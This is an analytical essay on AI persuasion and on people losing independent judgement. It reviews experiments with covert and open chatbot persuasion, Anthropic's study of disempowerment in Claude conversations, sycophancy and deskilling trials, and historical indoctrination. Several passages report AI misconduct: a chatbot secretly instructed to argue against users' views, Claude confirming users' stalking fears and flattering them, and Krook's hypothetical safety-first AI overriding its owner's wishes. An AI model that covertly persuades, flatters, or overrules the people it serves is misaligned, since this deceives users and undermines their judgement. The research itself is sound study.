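All these participants had agreed to discuss politics for money, so they were sure to hear the chatbot's arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion without that guarantee. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states had used it for about four weeks when the experiment began. The issue was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

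For eight weeks, 1,422 participants had a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. The researchers picked 632 of them at random to have one conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, and about four-fifths took part.

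| Measure | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in an imagined yes-or-no vote | 1 | 21 |

The last row comes from a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month. The researchers counted support as a yes, and opposition or neutrality as a no. A shift from mild support to neutrality therefore counted as a changed vote, but a shift from strong to mild opposition did not. The 1-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

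The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue its assigned side. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service to create more opportunities. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the gap between the covert chatbot's effect and the open conversation's. Among people whose chatbot did argue its assigned side, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

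Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas the last covert mention might have been weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these people were not a random group. Nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine.

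People who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but more people would probably notice.

The feed on X moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in about the same time, more than three times as much as the covert chatbot. The two experiments measured different opinions, so the comparison is loose, but exposure to political content probably explains part of the difference. About a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw were political, while only 0.7% of conversations on Velez's service were about the coming midterm elections.

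### From one person to a billion

The 21 points measure movement towards whichever side the chatbot argued. It argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents, so the figure does not mean that one voter in five was converted to a single cause. About 64% of participants were due to hear the case against and 36% the case for. If both groups had moved by 21 points, total support would have fallen by only about 6 points.

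An average shift along a scale is an even worse guide to how many people changed sides. A ten-point average could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that ten people in a hundred went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. If everyone moved ten points, the number who changed sides would depend on how many had started just short of the middle. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. But so did between 24% and 34% of those who talked to a human, and the later fading suggests that many converts did not stay converted.

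To estimate an effect on a population, an assessor has to include the people the message never reaches. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. Fading and opposition need steps of their own:

extra supporters = users × share reached × gain in support × share that lasts × share that rivals leave

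Suppose the care-home chain pays for the assistant to argue, openly and at length, for moving public money from home care to care homes. Suppose also that the billion users form one electorate and that support rises by 20 points, as in Velez's open conversation. The other figures are guesses, although the experiments suggest that about 40% of the gain could remain after a month and 15% after ten months.

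| Step | Only when users raise the subject | A push just before a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share reached | 5% | 50% |
| Gain in support among them | 20 points | 20 points |
| Share of the gain that lasts until the vote | 25% | 50% |
| Share left after rivals have argued back | 50% | 100% |
| Extra supporters | 1.25 million | 50 million |
| Change in total support | 0.125 points | 5 points |

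An eighth of a point would change the result only in a near-tie, but five points would turn a 46–54 defeat into a win. The persuader is equally skilled in both columns, so the fortyfold difference comes entirely from reach, timing and opposition. All three depend partly on the company, which can raise a subject, choose when to raise it, and decide which side the assistant will argue. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when rival campaigns have equal access to the best AI, the company supplying it could favour one side in these ways.

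The covert result takes fewer steps to scale up because its 1-point effect is already an average over everyone with the covert chatbot, including the 40% who never saw a mention. Multiplying it by the share reached would adjust for them twice. For a billion users, the effect would mean 10 million extra supporters before any fading or opposition, but the confidence interval runs from 16 million fewer supporters to 37 million more.

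### Single opinions, lasting values and a lifetime of exposure

Participants in these experiments mostly changed their answers on single issues, often ones they had hardly thought about, and none lost the ability to revise a moral view. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. In the study on X, party identity, which is closer to a lasting value, did not change. The University of St.Gallen's summary of that study suggests that deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. They may also hardly shift at all, and an experiment of this length can't distinguish between these possibilities.

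We can't simply scale these results up to a lifetime either. Suppose each conversation moves someone ten points, and 40% of any shift survives for a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points just after each conversation. With one a day and the same steady rate of fading, it would level off at more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. Repeated conversations must therefore have less effect at some point, but nobody knows when. In Velez, people whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had over twice as many persuasive conversations but moved no further, which is a small hint that the effect may weaken early.

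These chatbots also tried to change minds by arguing, whereas the assistant mostly agrees with its users and praises them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint, reports a closer test, in which some participants talked to an AI instructed to strengthen their political views and others to one instructed to weaken them. The second group became less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the first group became no more confident. This counts against the idea that a few agreeable conversations entrench people's views, though it doesn't rule out that years of approval could.

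Experiments with individuals would miss some of the largest effects. If the assistant changed what newspapers printed and what teachers taught, people who never used it would change too, and the measured difference between users and non-users would understate its effect. The participants were also adults who already had opinions. A child who grew up with the assistant might have no earlier view to return to when its influence faded. Research on states that have tried to indoctrinate a generation would be a better way to study this possibility.

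### Whether people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, thinks fears of mass persuasion rest on a mistaken belief that people are gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved not to listen. He says communication survived because people compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has something to gain. When they cannot do this, he says, they tend to reject the message.

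He adds that people often profess beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that leading Democrats were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, but most of the others did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review.

A 2018 review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact had, on average, almost no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to highly persuasive AI, but finds no evidence that it works outside studies. This is a strong argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, because a shift of one or two percentage points is hard to detect in an election result and the effects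 of opposing campaigns may cancel out.

The most direct reply comes from the 2026 experiments with human persuaders, in which the number of claims a persuader made predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. They may have been weighing reasons, as Mercier says people do, but they could not tell which claims were true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect. The AI systems produced roughly thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour, which is more than most people could inspect.

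Mercier could answer that the participants had little reason to be careful, since being wrong about a policy had no consequences for them, and that most of the shift disappeared anyway. I expect people to check more carefully when a stranger asks for their savings.

Unlike a stranger, the assistant has helped its users with their work and health for years and has usually been right. Mercier's account implies that a sensible listener should trust a source with such a record. If the assistant's owner misused that trust on a few subjects, the same checks that protect people from strangers would work in the owner's favour. Users could still compare the assistant's answers with what friends and newspapers say, unless they also relied on the assistant.

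His objection therefore applies most strongly to sudden conversion by an unfamiliar persuader, and less to slow influence from a source that people have good reason to trust. To test how much protection remains, an assessor could recruit volunteers who agree to let the assistant give them a few harmless wrong answers at some point in the coming year. The assessor would record what share of those answers users caught, and whether that share fell the longer they had used the assistant. This would measure their vigilance better than another survey of their opinions.

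## Measuring whether people lose the ability to judge for themselves

A person can keep all their opinions and still lose the habit of judging for themselves. Suppose one of the assistant's users believes she owes her ageing father care, and still believes it ten years later. At the start she could explain why she owed it and how much she should give up for it, but by then she asks the assistant whenever the question comes up and does what it suggests.

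Researchers have no agreed way to detect whether people are losing the ability to judge for themselves. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, found six ways of describing the self that AI might affect. Some researchers search conversations for signs that people are handing over their judgement, and others run experiments on how chatbots affect their users. A few take the chatbot away and test how well people manage without it. This is the most direct test of an ability, but the best-known trials of this kind have tested mathematics and programming, not moral judgement.

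### Handing over judgement to Claude

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, which researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a smaller research group released in January 2026. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Its central idea is situational disempowerment, which means that within whatever situation people find themselves:

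1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. their value judgements are not true to their own values, or
3. their actions don't fit their values.

Each is a matter of degree. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their view, and they might send it because they are short of time.

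This definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are capable of. The person who sent the misleading comment could still have written a better one, and someone who delegates a decision on a busy day may be as able to judge as before. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about lost judgement.

The researchers could not see users' real values or what most users did next, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates the potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

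One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each part of the definition. For value judgements, occasionally asking the AI's opinion counted as mild, and saying "I only trust your ethical guidance" counted as severe. The software grouped and summarised similar conversations so that no researcher had to read anyone's private messages.

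Severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand for each part of the definition. We can apply these rates to the assistant example if we assume that each of its billion users has one conversation a day, and that the assistant resembles Claude during the study week in December 2025, with similar users and topics.

| What the model detected | Rate for Claude | Daily conversations with the assistant |
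|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 760,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 480,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 170,000 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 480,000 |
| Signs that a user had actually taken distorted actions | 0.018% | 180,000 |

A conversation can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count some more than once. The researchers looked for actual harm in both moderate and severe cases, so the figure in the last row can be higher than the figure for severe potential. They found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample.

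The number of people affected is much less certain. The 480,000 daily conversations about value judgements might come from the same 480,000 people, who hand over their moral judgement every day. If the conversations were instead spread at random across all users, about 160 million people would have at least one in a year, since 1 − (1 − 1/2,100)<sup>365</sup> is 16%. The first pattern would be more worrying, although it involves only 0.05% of users, because one such conversation a year is unlikely to make anyone lose the habit of judging for themselves. The study examined each conversation separately, so its results don't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

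These totals are probably too low for the assistant because about 40% of Claude conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. If a fifth of the assistant's conversations were about relationships, that topic alone would produce 16 million moderate or severe cases a day.

The rating model's mistakes could make the totals too high or too low. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". When real cases are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the totals. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of its severe ratings in that category would be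 wrong. The totals could also be too low, because the first filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

In the summaries, Claude went wrong more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing falsehoods, which it seldom did. For instance, it answered "CONFIRMED" when users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. It also told people that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote romantic messages that they appeared to send word for word. Some later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

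Users usually asked for these answers and rarely objected to them. Anthropic concludes that users were giving up their judgement voluntarily, and that making Claude less sycophantic would not be enough to stop this. The study also treats some deference as harmless, such as a child's to a parent. Deference is less clearly voluntary when the user is in crisis, and about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

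### The rise over time and the approval ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

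The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rate rose over months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared at once. Anthropic also says that its newer models are generally less sycophantic. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the trend, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

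The trend may also have come from a change in who left ratings or what they rated. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 40 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 80 rated conversations remain and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25%, although nobody is worse off. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but weak evidence that people are losing their judgement.

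In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having actually acted or judged against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. An assistant retrained on such ratings might therefore learn to avoid writing messages that end friendships, but also to encourage delusions that users never see through.

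OpenAI trained partly on raw user ratings before the flattering GPT-4o update, but many companies use a reward model instead. *Who's in Charge?* tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers invented 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. So this model did not favour disempowering answers, as users appear to, but it did not select against them either.

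### Experiments on flattery and companionship

Records of conversations cannot show whether chatbots weaken people's judgement or whether people who already doubt their judgement turn to chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments that can show cause and effect. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's answer that either supported or criticised the writer. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

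| Supportive AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The supportive AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This comes close to measuring judgement, because someone who stops considering the other side judges with less information. Participants were about as likely to call the supportive AI fair or objective as the critical one, so they did not seem to recognise its bias.

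But neither experiment included a group without AI, and the critical chatbot was biased too, so we can't tell from the comparison whether support made people too sure of themselves, criticism made them too apologetic, or both. In the real disputes, nobody established who was in the wrong, so feeling more justified was not necessarily a mistake. The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong, because it refers to people saying, after one conversation, that they would use a chatbot again.

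A longer trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured dependence more directly, with a questionnaire about feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it was unavailable. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

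The assigned conditions made little difference. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who typed, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Personal topics made people very slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones but slightly less dependent. These comparisons are imperfect because the voices themselves led people to talk for longer.

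The heaviest chatbot users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led some of them to talk more. Socialising also fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no group that used no chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

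This evidence is relevant because people check their views by discussing them with others. If heavy use did reduce contact with friends, it would weaken one of the main ways users notice that the assistant is wrong. None of the evidence measures judgement, though, since lonely people can still judge well.

### What happens when the help disappears

Trials of learning come closer to measuring an ability. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During maths practice, some pupils had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some had neither. Compared with pupils without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Those with the hint-giving version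 scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

Adults learning a skill showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz right afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the group without AI scored 67%. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations generally did better than those who let the AI write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

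In these trials, people failed to acquire a skill. A study of doctors at Polish clinics, published in a Lancet journal in 2025, comes closer to showing people losing a skill they already had. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they had become used to AI, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

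Each generation has to learn moral judgement afresh, so failing to acquire it matters as much as losing it. A child who always asked an AI assistant whether a friend had been treated unfairly might never learn to work it out. But nobody can infer the size of that effect from maths exams, because moral questions come up all day, often with nobody to consult. Even a heavy user would therefore get a good deal of practice.

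### Krook's guardianship for the whole species

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp argues that the loss of skills is an existential risk that most people overlook. Krook assumes that people have free will and that no reward could make up for losing their autonomy. He also assumes that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, that people will then hand over more and more decisions until choosing for themselves means accepting worse results, and that institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones. Krook argues that people who no longer make decisions will lose the skills for making them, including critical thinking.

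The AI in this argument tries to do what is best for people, so making AI share human values would not solve the problem. Krook cites insurance data showing 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. He then imagines a car that puts safety first and won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. He compares the end result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers incapable. Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Krook thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could place all of humanity under a similar arrangement for its own good.

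The comparison works better for lost control than for lost skills. Spears toured and choreographed dances during those years, and in 2021 she told the judge clearly that she wanted her life back. She could still judge for herself but had lost the power to act on her judgement. Krook's scenario is worse because people would also lose the ability to make that speech, but his evidence for this further loss is weak. He relies partly on a Microsoft survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. He infers that their skills had atrophied, but the survey measured self-reported effort, and people can make less effort without losing the underlying skill.

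Krook's third assumption also needs more support. An AI might know much better than I do how to reach an aim, but someone has to decide which aims count before we can say that its choices give me a better life. If I care about choosing my own career, a better-paid job that the AI picked for me is not simply a better result. People could also accept the AI's advice on tax and ignore its advice on marriage. Krook calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable" at the start, but later says only that relearning may take a long time, which doesn't mean the loss is permanent.

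### Comparing people with simple machines

Krook worries that people will become more like machines, and Frischmann and Selinger (2018) propose a way to test for this in *Re-Engineering Humanity*. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if an observer who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Frischmann and Selinger instead ask whether an environment can make a person indistinguishable from a simple machine. Their machine doesn't try to deceive the observer, so it doesn't matter for their test that chatbots can now pass for people.

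Frischmann and Selinger propose tests of calculation, random number generation, rationality and common sense. In each test, an observer first checks whether the person can be told apart from a machine in that respect. If not, someone has to judge whether that matters. They think that a person who calculates like a machine has lost nothing essential, but that common sense and rationality are part of being human.

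The second step is necessary because people can look like machines for harmless reasons. At one Turing competition, three judges thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a computer. In 2014 a journalist mistook an American Express call-centre worker in India for a machine, apparently because English was her second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that her script also contributed. If so, the job helped make her sound mechanical, and she could presumably talk normally after her shift. A test in one environment is therefore weak evidence of what a person can do outside it.

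For the assistant, a suitable simple machine would be a program that always accepts its advice. An assessor could give volunteers a mixture of sound and clearly poor recommendations and count how often they rejected each kind. Comparing the two rejection rates corrects a flaw in the earlier test of planted wrong answers, which counts only the errors people catch, so that someone who distrusted everything would get full marks.

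| Volunteer | Rejects sound advice | Rejects poor advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the advice | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Accepts nearly everything | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Distrusts the assistant | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The accepting volunteer behaves almost exactly like the program. The distrustful one looks more independent but is no better at telling good advice from bad. To find out whether the accepting volunteer had lost the ability or just wasn't using it, the assessor could offer a reward for spotting poor advice and see whether the difference grew.

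### Which skills people can afford to lose

*Who's in Charge?* offers a way to separate harmless losses from serious ones, which is needed for both Krook's argument and the machine tests. On this view, losing a skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has not been disempowered.

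This distinction excludes much of what alarms Krook. A student who told an interviewer that she could no longer spell without autocorrect can still decide what she wants to write. But some skills are also part of how people judge for themselves. Drafting a difficult letter to a sister is partly a matter of style, but it is also how the writer discovers whether she is angry or hurt. Someone who delegates arithmetic may stop noticing when a politician's figures are absurd, even though arithmetic seems safe to delegate. A skill is safest to lose when people can check the machine's result without it, as they can when satellite navigation brings them to the right street.

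AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A short conversation with a chatbot that responded to those reasons reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Their belief in other conspiracy theories also fell a little, which suggests that some had learned more than a single correction. But the chatbot supplied the counterarguments, and the experiment did not test whether participants could now find such arguments themselves.

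The Turkish trial also suggests that design matters, since hints avoided the harm that ready-made answers caused, though they didn't leave pupils better at maths than those without AI. A similar trial could test moral judgement by randomly giving new users a version of the assistant that gives verdicts, a version that first asks for their own view and raises the other side's case, or no assistant. A year later, they would all work through unfamiliar dilemmas alone. Without having to decide which answers were right, the assessor could record whether people noticed who was affected, could state the case against their own view, and changed their answer when a relevant fact changed but not when only the wording did.

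## Learning from states that tried to remake their people

The chatbot experiments lasted weeks or months, and even a careful trial of the assistant might last only a year. Some governments have tried to shape people's beliefs for decades while controlling the schools, the press and the police. Their record is the main evidence on what deliberate mass influence can do over that length of time. None of them ran a controlled experiment on a whole population, so researchers mostly look for natural experiments, in which historical accident exposed one group to the influence but not a similar group. The reliability of these comparisons depends on how similar the two groups were.

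### Children who grew up under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial hatred throughout the curriculum. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its training handbook were about racial ideology.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, tested whether the indoctrination had a lasting effect by comparing Germans born in different decades. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 10% of people born in the 1930s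 were committed anti-Semites by this measure, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. Those born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and had since lived for at least fifty years in states that rejected Nazism.

The effect was stronger where anti-Semitism already had support. From the 1890s, parties with a purely anti-Jewish programme had stood in national elections. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that growing up under the Nazis added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed anti-Semites in places where those parties had won no votes, and about 12 points where they had won a fifth of the vote. The effect was no larger in places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. The researchers infer that schools and youth groups caused most of the effect, but they could not test this by comparing towns with and without them, because every town had both.

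The attitudes also spread to people the Nazis never taught. In towns where the 1930s generation included the most extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than the old election results would predict. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) had already found evidence that parents passed such attitudes on to their children.

The main weakness is that people born in different decades differ in more than schooling. Those born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, which may have affected how they saw other groups. The 1920s generation also fits the theory poorly. It had more years of indoctrination and its average views were unusually hostile, but its men were no more likely than other people to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS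 and died. In support, they show that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity.

Nobody had asked the same questions in 1945, so the study can't show how much the indoctrination had faded. The 10% might be nearly everyone the indoctrination ever convinced, or only a small fraction of them.

### East Germans after reunification

The Allies divided Germany in 1945, and its two halves lived under opposite economic systems until they reunited in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, used this division to study how communism affects what people want from the state. Respondents to a large household survey had said in 1997 and 2002 whether they thought the state or private organisations should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care.

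In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and families to say that the state was mostly or entirely responsible for the financial security of people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. Over the next five years, the gap shrank by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification, or one to two generations. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

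The forecast rested on only two surveys and now looks optimistic. When researchers repeated the questions in 2017, the gap remained and was closing much more slowly. On security for the sick, it had narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. On some questions, even young adults born after reunification leaned towards the state if a parent had lived in East Germany.

Wanting a generous welfare state doesn't mean that someone's values have been damaged, and it may be sensible for people who benefit from one. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for the public money flowing to the poorer East, the gap shrank by about a quarter.

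A more serious objection is that the two populations already differed before Germany was divided. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had argued that East and West were much alike before 1945, with almost identical incomes, but Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found large differences in county records from the 1920s.

| In the mid-1920s | Future East Germany | Future West Germany |
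|---|---|---|
| Vote for the Communist Party | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties | 40.6% | 25.4% |
| Blue-collar share of the workforce | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Protestant share of the population | 91% | 49% |

About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left were better educated and more often self-employed than West Germans, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state.

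A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 1945 half of East Germans wanted an active state, but only 30% did among the fifth who later left. Support among those who stayed would be 55%, even though nobody had changed their mind. That 5-point rise is roughly a third of the gap found in 1997.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the same individuals would not have moved towards Western views after 1990 if the gap came only from who left. That shift does show that people's views respond to the system they live under. But it doesn't establish how much of the original gap communism created, because people could have moved closer whatever had caused it. Becker and colleagues conclude only that some of the effect may have other causes, and they did not calculate a corrected figure.

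### New textbooks in China

The Chinese government introduced new high-school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and each switch applied only to students just starting high school. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these dates in *Curriculum and Ideology* to separate the effect of the books from other changes. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who came from 29 provinces.

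Suppose one province switched to the new textbooks in 2007 and another in 2008. Students who started in 2006 used the old books in both provinces, while those who started in 2007 used the new ones only in the first. If trust in officials was 8 points higher among the 2007 starters than the 2006 starters in the first province, but only 3 points higher in the second, the estimated effect of the new textbooks is 5 points.

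As the government intended, students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and unrestrained democracy. The government had also wanted them to care more about the environment, but their support for environmental protection fell slightly if it changed at all, perhaps because they saw such protection as a threat to economic growth. Their sense of a national identity shared across ethnic groups did not clearly change.

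The effects on behaviour were mixed. The students were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not measurably change. Cantoni and colleagues point out that students in Beijing had few opportunities for political activity anyway.

Students at one of China's most selective universities are not typical, since they got there by learning their textbooks exceptionally well. The comparison is also between two official curricula, so it measures what a revision added and may reveal little about what twelve years of state schooling had already done to both groups. Too little time had passed to show whether the new attitudes would last.

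### Free access to the uncensored internet

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested what happens when people can get around a state's control of information. Among 1,800 university students in Beijing, a randomly chosen group had free software for 18 months that bypassed the government's blocks on foreign websites. For four of those months, some of this group also received small incentives to visit Western news sites.

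Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the software, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. The incentives made a large difference. Students who received them kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. Students in the incentive group also knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. More of them planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. Across all outcomes combined, the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

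The paper's subtitle asks whether Chinese censorship resembles *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the state forbids information, or *Brave New World*, where nobody wants it. It seems to resemble both. The students showed little interest in foreign news at first, but four months of encouragement changed that. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." The same encouragement would not have worked on Huxley's citizens.

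Random assignment makes this the strongest of the four designs, but the study covered a small group at a time when the government largely tolerated such software. Most of the changes in behaviour were also only planned, and people often don't carry out their plans. If millions of people had started reading foreign news, the government would probably have tightened the blocks.

### What China's social credit system does

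Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls China's social credit system "more bogeyman than reality", though people often cite it as an example of population-wide conditioning. In the popular version, the state watches everything its citizens do and gives each of them a single score that determines how they may live, which would be close to Skinner's programme on a national scale. Brussee's *China's social credit score* quotes a claim that anyone whose score drops to 950 must undergo re-education.

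China's social credit system began with business. According to The Wire China (2023), its pioneer, Lin Junyue, studied 17 American laws on credit and proposed judging companies by how trustworthy they were. The country's leader, Jiang Zemin, announced plans for a national system in 2002. Schaefer (2020), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, describes the part that covers companies as a new way of regulating markets. The main penalties for individuals come from courts, which can bar people from buying plane or high-speed train tickets if they defy an order to pay a debt.

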